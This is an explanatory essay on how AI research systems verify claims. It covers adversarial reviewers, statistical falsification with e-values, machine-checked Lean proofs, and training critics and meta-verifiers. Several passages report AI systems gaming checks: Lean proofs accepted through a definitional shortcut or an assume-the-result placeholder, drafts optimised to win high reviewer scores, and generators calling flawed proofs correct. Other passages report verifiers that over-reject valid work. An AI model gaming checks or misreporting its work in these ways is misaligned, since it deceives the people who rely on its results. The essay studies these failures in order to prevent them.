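Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia repeats a cycle in which a generator writes a proof, a verifier checks it and a reviser repairs it, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). The agent runs on an advanced version of the model Gemini Deep Think, so these components have different roles but don't use models from different developers. Aletheia can also search the web, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as a way to check theorems and avoid fabrication.

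Separating the roles helps only if the verifier doesn't inherit the generator's reasoning. *QED* (2026), which describes a similar open-source system, reports that the prover and verifier fell into circular reasoning when they shared a context, so the system runs them as separate agents. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted only 17 of 214 attempted proofs. A model can evidently be strict with proofs from another copy of itself, although the acceptance rate doesn't show whether it accepted the right ones.

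Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet released. A challenger must also look for prior work, as a second test of Aletheia shows. Researchers used it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open, and classified 13 as addressed. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature.

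A proof checker cannot catch a false claim of novelty, because the proof may be correct. The database's "open" label is also weak evidence of novelty. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that ten problems the database had not marked as solved already had published solutions.

### Orders to destroy, improve or score

Challengers with the same tools can behave differently because of their instructions. Suppose three of them receive the false report about the image-processing library. The first is told to disprove the claim, so it searches for the length check and files it as a refutation. The second is told to improve the report. It might add a missing line number and change "critical" to "potentially serious", but the report would still describe a flaw that doesn't exist. The third is told to score the report and gives it 6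 out of 10, which gives the generator very little information about what is wrong.

An order to improve suits AlphaLab's scoring program because the system needs a working program and cannot simply withdraw it. Such an order is riskier when the right response may be to give up the claim. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a system that designs algorithms and proves that they work, and several reviewers examine its work from different perspectives. The reviews caught many bugs and reduced overclaiming, but even when they exposed a flaw, the system often made a local repair instead of a more original change of direction.

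Scores are convenient for ranking claims, but a generator that revises its work to raise a score may learn to do so without improving the work. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from the development of a system that carries out research and writes papers. One draft received high scores from reviewers built on several companies' models, although human readers would have found its abstract absurd from the first sentence. Using models from different companies did not prevent the problem, because their judgment was poor in the same way.

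A challenger told to destroy a claim raises specific objections, but it has no reason to stop when the claim is sound, as Kenton and colleagues found with their critic. Designers therefore need to limit what counts as a successful attack. Agarwal requires evidence from the code, while AlphaLab limits the number of rounds.

In Sun and colleagues' system, an adjudicator screens attacks on a paper before the writer revises it. Auditors first look for places where the paper no longer reads like human scientific writing, and an ordinary reviewer evaluates it. A "killer reviewer" then acts as someone who has already decided to reject the paper and builds the strongest case against it, including objections that a hostile or careless reader might raise. The adjudicator, an agent in the role of a conference's area chair, decides which of these attacks the paper already answers, and the writer has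 to address only the rest. The researchers do not compare papers produced with and without the killer reviewer, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

Agarwal didn't compare different orders either. Changing the order may alter only how readily a model objects, as it did for GPT-5.2 Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) requires its verifier to write out the missing detail in each step of a proof, keeping to the original line of reasoning, rather than asking it to find faults. The aim is to replace a hidden judgement with written work. A model can call any step unclear, whether or not it is, but if it tries to fill in a false step, it must either leave a gap or write down a mistake that someone else can find.

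## What counts as evidence against a claim?

An objection can rest on anything from a hunch to a proof. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, with examples based on the false report about the image-processing library. The last column shows which side must respond.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Who bears the burden next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare opinion | "This flaw is probably not real." | The challenger, which has not yet given a reason |
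| Argument tied to a specific line or source | "The loading routine rejects data longer than 256 bytes before this function runs." | The generator, which must explain why the length check doesn't prevent the overflow |
| Reproducible test or counterexample | A script feeds the library an oversized image, and the library refuses it. | The generator, which must show that the test is faulty or beside the point |
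| Machine-checked proof | A computer checks a proof that no image can make the function write outside its block of memory. | The challenger, until it shows that the theorem matches the claim; after that the generator, which can only dispute the checker |

Forms of evidence are ranked by how much the adjudicator has to take on trust. A bare opinion has to be taken entirely on trust. If an argument cites a line or a source, the adjudicator can look it up, but may still misread it or accept a bad inference from it. A test replaces the inference with a result that anyone can reproduce, but it covers only the cases it tries. For example, an image library may reject the test image and still be vulnerable because another function calls the copying code directly. A proof would cover every image. Counterexamples are an exception to this ranking, since one is enough to refute a general claim. The claim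 that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40, where the result is 41², so no machine-checked proof is needed to refute it.

An opinion can be right but of little use. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a 60-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, reasoning that proofs of this famous problem almost always contain one. The proof did contain an error, but the review did not help Fukui find it.

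The reviewer also suggested rewriting the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and doing so exposed the gap. The proof works only if certain polynomials never take square values, but the manuscript showed only that they were not squares of other polynomials, which is a weaker condition. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

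The generator has the initial burden of proof, so a challenger doesn't have to refute a claim that has no evidence behind it. But the system should record such a claim as "not shown" rather than "refuted". The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) enforces this distinction with a program that checks the judge's answer. The judge can answer "supported" or "refuted" only if it rated at least one passage as pointing that way with a confidence of at least 0.6. If passages point both ways, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". The judge can also answer "not enough information".

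The burden of proof can also shift as the stakes rise. In Agarwal's procedure, it is on the opponents at first, so that real flaws aren't casually dismissed. Before anyone reports a flaw, the burden shifts to the side making the claim, which protects maintainers from speculative reports.

Sources can also differ in strength. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to check whether an agent has completed its task. One of the system's rules ranks a database record above anything in a conversation. In one test, an agent had to verify a customer's identity. The researchers deleted the step that logged the verification but kept the rest of the conversation. The program from Veritas rejected the run, while one written without the rule accepted the conversation as proof.

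Another advantage of a test is that the challenger can give it to others. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) keeps the evidence behind each verdict so that others can replay and dispute it. In one case, a benchmark had rewarded a program that broke the task's acceptance condition, and the system kept a counterexample that anyone could run.

### When every reviewer is wrong

In Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist. They included all ten agents assigned to review it, one of which was an arbiter that used a stronger model.

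The supposed flaw concerned messages that the sender encrypts with a one-off key. The sender adds padding, which is filler in a fixed format, to that key and then encrypts it for the recipient. In a Bleichenbacher attack, the attacker sends the recipient's software many altered copies of the encrypted key. If the software's responses reveal which copies have valid padding after decryption, the attacker can gradually work out the key.

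The agents reasoned that valid padding means the software has recovered the real key, so it would respond differently to valid and invalid padding. This is true of the original message, but an altered copy that happens to have valid padding contains a wrong key. Decryption then fails just as it does when the padding is invalid, and the attacker learns nothing. One agent in a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two with wrong keys returned identical values.

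The agents assumed that something true in normal use was also true during an attack. Adding reviewers did not help because they all started from the same assumption. Three test cases are not many, but anyone can check the explanation for the result, so the refutation is stronger than three cases alone would make it. Agarwal attributes the failure partly to a habit of pure reasoning carried over from reviewing the C++ standard. With OpenSSL, the agents could have run the code from the start.

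Three agents made another shared mistake while checking whether the encryption library wolfSSL wipes private keys from memory. They read the same passage of a specification and all assumed the wrong byte order. Byte order determines, for example, whether the bytes 1 and 0 mean 256 or 1. Here an opposing agent's reasoning was enough to correct the mistake without a test. That agent had both a fresh context and a stronger model, so it is unclear which mattered.

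Agents can also share a gap in their information. Several agreed that part of the C++ standard was a defect when it was a deliberate design decision. The only record of the decision was in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal, and the agents had not seen that list.

Tests can also give false results. In the wolfSSL campaign, one test program appeared to confirm that the library leaked secret data. The program had detected its own calculation of a nonce, a number that cryptographic software uses only once, instead of a leak from the library. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour and not its own. A simple safeguard is to run the test on a version of the software that is known to be safe. If the test still reports a leak, it is measuring something other than a leak.

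### When agreement carries information

Agarwal concludes that only an empirical test should raise confidence, not unanimity among agents. He applies this to rejections as well, because agents once unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real.

The rule is sensible but slightly too strong. Suppose half of all flaw reports are false, and each reviewer endorses every true report and 20% of the false ones. One endorsement raises the probability that a report is true from 50% to 83%. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, ten endorsements reduce the probability that the report is false to about one in ten million.

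Suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes come from an assumption they all share. Then 10% of the false reports fool every reviewer, and no number of endorsements can raise the probability that a report is true above 91%. The first endorsement is still useful, but the tenth adds almost nothing.

Agarwal documents three cases in which agents unanimously agreed on something false. He doesn't say how often unanimous agents were right, so the cases show that agreement can fail badly, but not how often.

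Agreement among reviewers is more informative when they would be wrong for different reasons. Ten agents that read the same code may share one mistaken assumption, whereas an agent that runs the code can discover that the assumption is false. The verdict can also depend on who selects the evidence. In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026), an agent looks for the equations behind simulated data, and a fixed verifier judges its proposals. Letting the agent choose which view of the data the verifier received was enough to change the verdict.

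Almost all the errors disappeared when the researchers required four prespecified views to agree. On one benchmark, though, a single fine-grained view did better than agreement and got every case right. Requiring several measurements to agree can compensate for their weaknesses, but may work less well than using one good measurement.

### Combining tests without fooling yourself

A single test could refute the OpenSSL claim, but many scientific claims need several tests, any of which may mislead by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system whose agents design a series of tests and combine the results while controlling the error rate. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot prove a hypothesis but can try to refute it.

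POPPER tests a claim by trying to refute the null hypothesis, which is that the claimed effect doesn't exist. If the claim is that a gene regulates an immune signal, the null hypothesis is that it does not. Refuting the null hypothesis supports the claim, but failing to refute it leaves the claim unproven and doesn't show that the claim is false.

One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis, for example that the gene is no more active in the relevant cells than in others. A language model checks that this consequence follows from the hypothesis, and another agent writes and runs the analysis. This produces a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here means confirming a false claim.

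Agents that can keep testing until a test supports their claim will confirm many false claims. If an agent runs up to five independent tests of a false claim and stops as soon as one gives a p-value below 0.1, it will confirm the claim 41% of the time. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

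An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, even by betting all the winnings on the next test. The chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is then at most one in ten. POPPER therefore multiplies the e-values and confirms the claim if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable Type I error rate. It can stop as soon as this happens without raising the error rate above α.

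The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It meets the definition because, when the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula's average over that range is 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p.

Suppose two tests give p-values of 0.01 and 0.04. Their e-values are 5 and 2.5, and the product is 12.5. This passes the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1 but fails the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10. The requirement is this strict so that testers can choose each new test in light of earlier results and stop at any time. A p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which lowers the product.

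Huang and colleagues give an example in which POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2:

- The first test looks for physical interactions between proteins. Its p-value is 1, so the total falls to 0.5.
- The second compares gene activity across tissues. Its p-value is 0.0088, and the total rises to 2.67.
- The third produces no result.
- The fourth examines rare genetic variants. Its p-value is 0.00047, and the total reaches 30.78, well past the threshold of 10.

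These totals fit κ = 0.5 only if the third test counted as an e-value of 0.5. Counting it this way is cautious, since leaving the test out would have doubled the final total.

The error guarantee depends on two conditions that a language model can break. First, each test must examine something that follows from the null hypothesis. For instance, a gene may be active in immune cells without regulating a particular signal, so finding it active there would not refute the null hypothesis that it does not regulate that signal. Second, the agent must choose each test before seeing the data for it, so POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests only descriptions of the tables, such as their column names.

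Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields and on two sets of 20 gene hypotheses that laboratory screening supported. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 and α set at 10%, POPPER confirmed 10.3% of the false hypotheses for the published findings and 8.2% and 8.5% for the two gene sets. It confirmed 64%, 58% and 59%, in the same order, of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true.

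Changes to the system raised the error rate. Without the check that each test was relevant, POPPER confirmed 34% and 30% of the false gene hypotheses. When the researchers replaced e-values with Fisher's combined test, a traditional way to pool p-values, the rate was between 17% and 31%. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, confirmed 78% of the false hypotheses in one gene set even with the full system. The mathematics can't prevent errors that arise when a model chooses invalid tests or calculates p-values incorrectly.

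Nine computational biologists also tried two tasks each. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster, but 18 tasks are too few to show that they are equally accurate. Among 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), and only one run involved invented information.

Shuffled data may also be an easier test than real false claims, which often come with misleading correlations. For example, two genes can be active in the same cells because a third gene controls both, and shuffling removes that correlation.

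Most confirmed claims can be false even when the Type I error rate is perfectly controlled. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 hypotheses and 50 are true. If POPPER confirms 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it confirms 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so 76% of its confirmations are wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One remedy is to divide α by the number of hypotheses, which keeps the chance of any false confirmation below α but also makes true claims harder to confirm.

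### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematical claims can have stronger evidence than any series of tests. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof is checked down to the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that this statement may differ from the intended claim.

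Two claims can differ only in the order of two phrases. "Everyone has a mother" is true, but "someone is everyone's mother" is false. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a similar error in work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The intended result needed one constant that works for every packing, but the version in the proof allowed a different constant for each packing.

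An AI system can write a proof that Lean's kernel accepts without proving what someone asked for. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because the proofs used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. A program can easily find such placeholders, but a misleading definition is harder to detect.

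Sometimes the code proves less than the paper claims. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he says that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but that in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

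Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would need to read to check the meaning of ten earlier results, which OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, but the statements take up only 55.6 kilobytes, or about 0.26% as much. But the statements use 218 definitions written for the release instead of the versions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which many experts have examined. The reader therefore has to check these definitions as well as the theorems. The release's own records list reviews by agents and include no mention of a human expert.

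One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. A critic objected that the groups in the construction do not meet one of the conjecture's conditions, and others found apparent mistakes in the criticism. The dispute was unresolved on 28 August, four weeks after the release. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel should already have checked that the groups meet it, and any remaining doubt would concern the other definitions.

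Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can fully check whether a formal statement matches a question in ordinary language. Comparing the two formally would require translating the question into formal terms, and that translation would be open to the same doubt. This rules out a proof that the meanings match, but a model may still be good at spotting mismatches. For example, a challenger could point to a definition and explain what it leaves out. Even a machine-checked proof therefore depends partly on arguments about specific lines, which are a weaker kind of evidence.

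Good design can make this weak point much smaller. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts all the definitions and main statements that a reader must check into one 170-line file, less than 1% of the project. A tool called comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly those statements.

Using a statement that experts wrote before the proof existed is safer still. Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, used such a statement. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain known points and on one particular line. Mathlib already contained a formal version, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version.

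Fukui explains why the earlier scrutiny was valuable. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigned one that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, the original formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual hypothesis. Mathematicians showed that the value was not zero, and the current statement excludes that point.

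### Is an unread proof evidence?

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton reject much of this reasoning. In 1979, they and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that formal proofs of computer programs would never get this treatment. After OpenAI's October release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* with three objections: the formal statement may be wrong, the checker may be wrong, and a proof that nobody can read is useless even if correct.

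The objection about formal statements is the strongest, and supporters of machine checking largely accept it. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, is always 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excluded such cases. Checking a proof with a kernel would not have revealed that their definition was too broad for the solids they had in mind.

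But DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal checking will never succeed for truly interesting theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, and so is Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof in September 2026.

The checker can also fail. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker, also missed the errors. Like the agents that reviewed OpenSSL, the two checkers agreed because they shared a blind spot.

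Lean's developers responded with more checkers, including formally verified ones. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes writing one of these, con-leche, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel checked all 175,187 files, and both nanoda and con-leche accepted the exported proof. Some trust is still necessary, because the proof that con-leche works also depends on software. But an error would have to get past several programs with different designs, one of which comes with a proof of its reliability.

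DeMillo and Lipton object that a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and teaches mathematicians nothing they can apply elsewhere. That may be a serious loss for mathematics, but an adjudicator deciding whether a theorem is true needs only that bit, provided the theorem is stated correctly.

Two replies to the 1979 argument also apply here. Fukui agrees that acceptance is a social process but argues that its timing has changed, so that people now have to scrutinise the statement before the proof arrives and work out afterwards why the theorem is true. Kallel and El Louadi agree that unread proofs do not create belief, but say it was wrong to conclude that mechanical checking was futile.

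DeMillo and Lipton also put the entire burden of showing that a result matters on whoever produces it. They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and defend its definitions against questions from the audience. This would be a good way to find out whether the theorem means what its producer says, but a poor way to find a faulty step in millions of lines of code.

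## How are mistaken objections caught?

An objection can itself be false. Models asked to look for faults often report ones that aren't there, partly because the request makes them stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models short programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs in one standard set (26%). When also told to explain and fix whatever it rejected, it rejected 120 (73%), but it also caught the four buggy programs it had accepted before.

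GPT-4o had to give its verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation could not have led it to reject the code. Asking for faults was apparently enough to lower its threshold for rejection. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26% to 36%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (26% to 34%).

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model said in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's suggested fix on the same tests. If the original already passes, the objection has little support.

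Newer models have a related problem of rejecting valid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems, which experts had already graded. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a customary omission or unusual notation as a real error. Despite this strictness, it also accepted 112 invalid proofs.

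Instructions can push the threshold for objecting back up. A prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) allows a verifier to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer. If the verifier is unsure, it must accept the solution "rather than hallucinating an error". It must also accept an incomplete proof if the calculations and the final answer are right. That suits exercises with a numerical answer, but it could let through a research proof whose missing step is false.

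### A second round of review

AlphaLab limits its review rounds. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) measured what a second round adds. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then wrote follow-up questions. A separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer session used the answers to look for more errors.

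The second round raised the average number of false objections per item from 5.2 to 8.5. Recall also rose, from 53% to 61%, while precision fell from 30% to 20%. Song later wrote in a paper on cross-model review that false objections rose "without improving recall", which doesn't match the original figures. The second round added about nine false objections for every new error it found, and it found no new errors in half of the items.

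Song attributes the false findings to the second prompt, which still asks for new errors after the first round has found the easy ones. In one case, six of the seven new findings were false, including style suggestions and speculative worries about performance. The conversation also distracted reviewers. In a pilot, they criticised the author's answers instead of the work under review, and telling them not to only reduced false objections from 11.4 to 10.5 per item.

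Extra computing power was more useful for running three separate first reviews and keeping only the findings that at least two of them shared. This scored 0.393 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.376 for a single review and 0.303 for two rounds.

The experiment tested one model on planted errors, and a program matched findings to those errors by line number and keywords. The program would therefore count a real flaw that nobody had planted as a false objection, although a manual check of 20 borderline cases found no such flaws. Song's later paper does not rely on this report's conclusions. Even if the figures hold elsewhere, a second round may be worthwhile when missing an error would be far worse than having to dismiss nine false objections.

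### CriticGPT and its successors

Another way to remove false objections is to have a person screen them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People rated critiques to train it, but a rater can't easily tell whether an obscure objection is right. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so raters knew at least one fault a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

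CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. The two results are connected because a critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one.

McAleese and colleagues made it possible to adjust the trade-off between catching more problems and inventing fewer. For each piece of code, their system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real problems but also invented more. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

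Contractors also wrote critiques using CriticGPT's as a first draft. These joint critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those contractors wrote alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its critiques. This filtering is imperfect because a convincing false objection can also mislead a person.

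*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer, part of the coding agent Codex. CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, whereas this reviewer can read a whole project and run programs. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further.

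The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They estimate the value of showing a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth showing if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to about 86%.

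Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate only roughly measures precision, since developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate more false alarms from the checks they use to train code generators, because catching mistakes matters more in training than saving a reader's time.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

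A model can also do the screening. Meta-verification means checking whether the problems a challenger reports exist and justify its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used it to train a mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their challenger, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists any problems and gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
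- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but there are minor errors or missing details
- 0 if there is a fatal error or a critical gap

Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs of competition problems. The researchers then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

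This reward depends only on the score, not the reasons given for it. Suppose step 7 of a proof assumes what it is supposed to prove. A verifier that misses this, invents an error in step 3 and scores the proof 0 still earns the full reward. A verifier that invents an error in a correct proof and lowers the score accordingly loses reward, so the loophole applies to flawed proofs. A false objection to a flawed proof is still harmful, because anyone who relies on it will revise step 3 and leave step 7 unchanged.

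To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are mistaken, and 0.5 if only some are. If all its reported faults are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

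R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is the earlier reward, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The formula multiplies the three, so a correct score supported only by invented faults now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for high grades from it. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the meta-verifier's mistakes, and grades from experts would have been better evidence.

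The meta-verifier is also designed to catch false objections, not missed errors. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The reward for accurate scores therefore has to discourage the verifier from missing errors. A verifier that gives a proof a score of 1 gets none of this reward if the proof deserves 0, but still gets half of it if the proof deserves 0.5.

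Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to the generator. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore weighted the generator's reward 76% on the proof's quality and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the generator presents it as correct and 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its faults.

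### How much does rewarding the reasons help?

Kong and colleagues tested this kind of training with a meta-verifier that, unlike DeepSeek's, could compare each analysis with one written by an expert. Its grades agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time, and they showed that models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave acceptable reasons for rejecting only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

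The researchers then trained one verifier with rewards for verdicts alone and another with rewards for both verdicts and reasons. On 94 new proofs, the first verifier rejected 67% of the invalid proofs and the second rejected 72%, a difference of only a few proofs that could be due to chance. Both accepted about 66% of the valid proofs, compared with 76% for the original model, so both kinds of training led to more false rejections.

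Most of the training examples were flawed proofs, which can teach a verifier to reject too readily. Adding more expert-marked examples, again mostly flawed, reduced the share of valid proofs it accepted to 57%. When the researchers added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired and checked, that share rose to 81%. A challenger apparently needs many examples of correct work in its training to learn when not to object, even if its reward also depends on the reasons it gives.

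### Labelling proofs automatically

As a generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new training examples:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of these checks support it.
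3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no problem in any analysis, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose a proof gets eight analyses (n = 8), each analysis that reports a problem gets five meta-checks (m = 5), and the lowest score needs at least two confirmed analyses to become the label (k = 2). The proof divides both sides of an equation by x − y but omits the case x = y, in which this is division by zero. The missing case is easy to add, so the correct score is 0.5. Five analyses find nothing wrong, while three report the missing case and score the proof 0.5. The meta-checks support these three by votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 4–1, so the label is 0.5. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have labelled the proof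 perfect.

Suppose one of the five favourable analyses instead claims that the proof uses a false inequality, and gives the proof 0. All five meta-checks find that the inequality is true. The lowest score is now 0, but no confirmed analysis supports it. The proof cannot get 1 either, because the missing case is a confirmed problem. The system therefore discards the proof or sends it to an expert. The false objection has prevented a correct label without producing a wrong one. If all eight analyses had overlooked the missing case, the proof would have entered the training data as perfect.

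This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no agreement rate.

Models from the same DeepSeek family fill every role. One model learned both verification and meta-verification, and the generator started as a copy of the verifier. If they all accept a certain kind of bad argument, no analysis will report it, and the resulting label of 1 will train the next verifier to accept it too.

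The best evidence that this did not do serious damage is expert grading of the final model's proofs. The experts found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

For these competitions, the system searched for a proof that passed 64 checks in a row, which even a correct proof would rarely do if false objections were common. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, the proof has about a 4% chance of passing all 64. With a false rejection rate of 1%, the chance is 53%. For the problems that the model fully solved, its proofs did pass all 64 checks.

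### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, but giving every checker its own checker would never end. One reason to stop adding checkers early is that checking a stated objection is often easier than finding it. A challenger may have to search all 100 steps of a proof, but someone checking an objection to step 63 can start there.

This advantage depends on the objection being specific. If a reviewer only alleges "faulty logic", the checker has to search the whole program. Even some specific objections are hard to check. If the challenger says that step 63 doesn't follow, the checker may have to prove the step to refute the objection. A report of "no errors found" gives the checker no place to start, so meta-verification is better suited to raising precision than recall.

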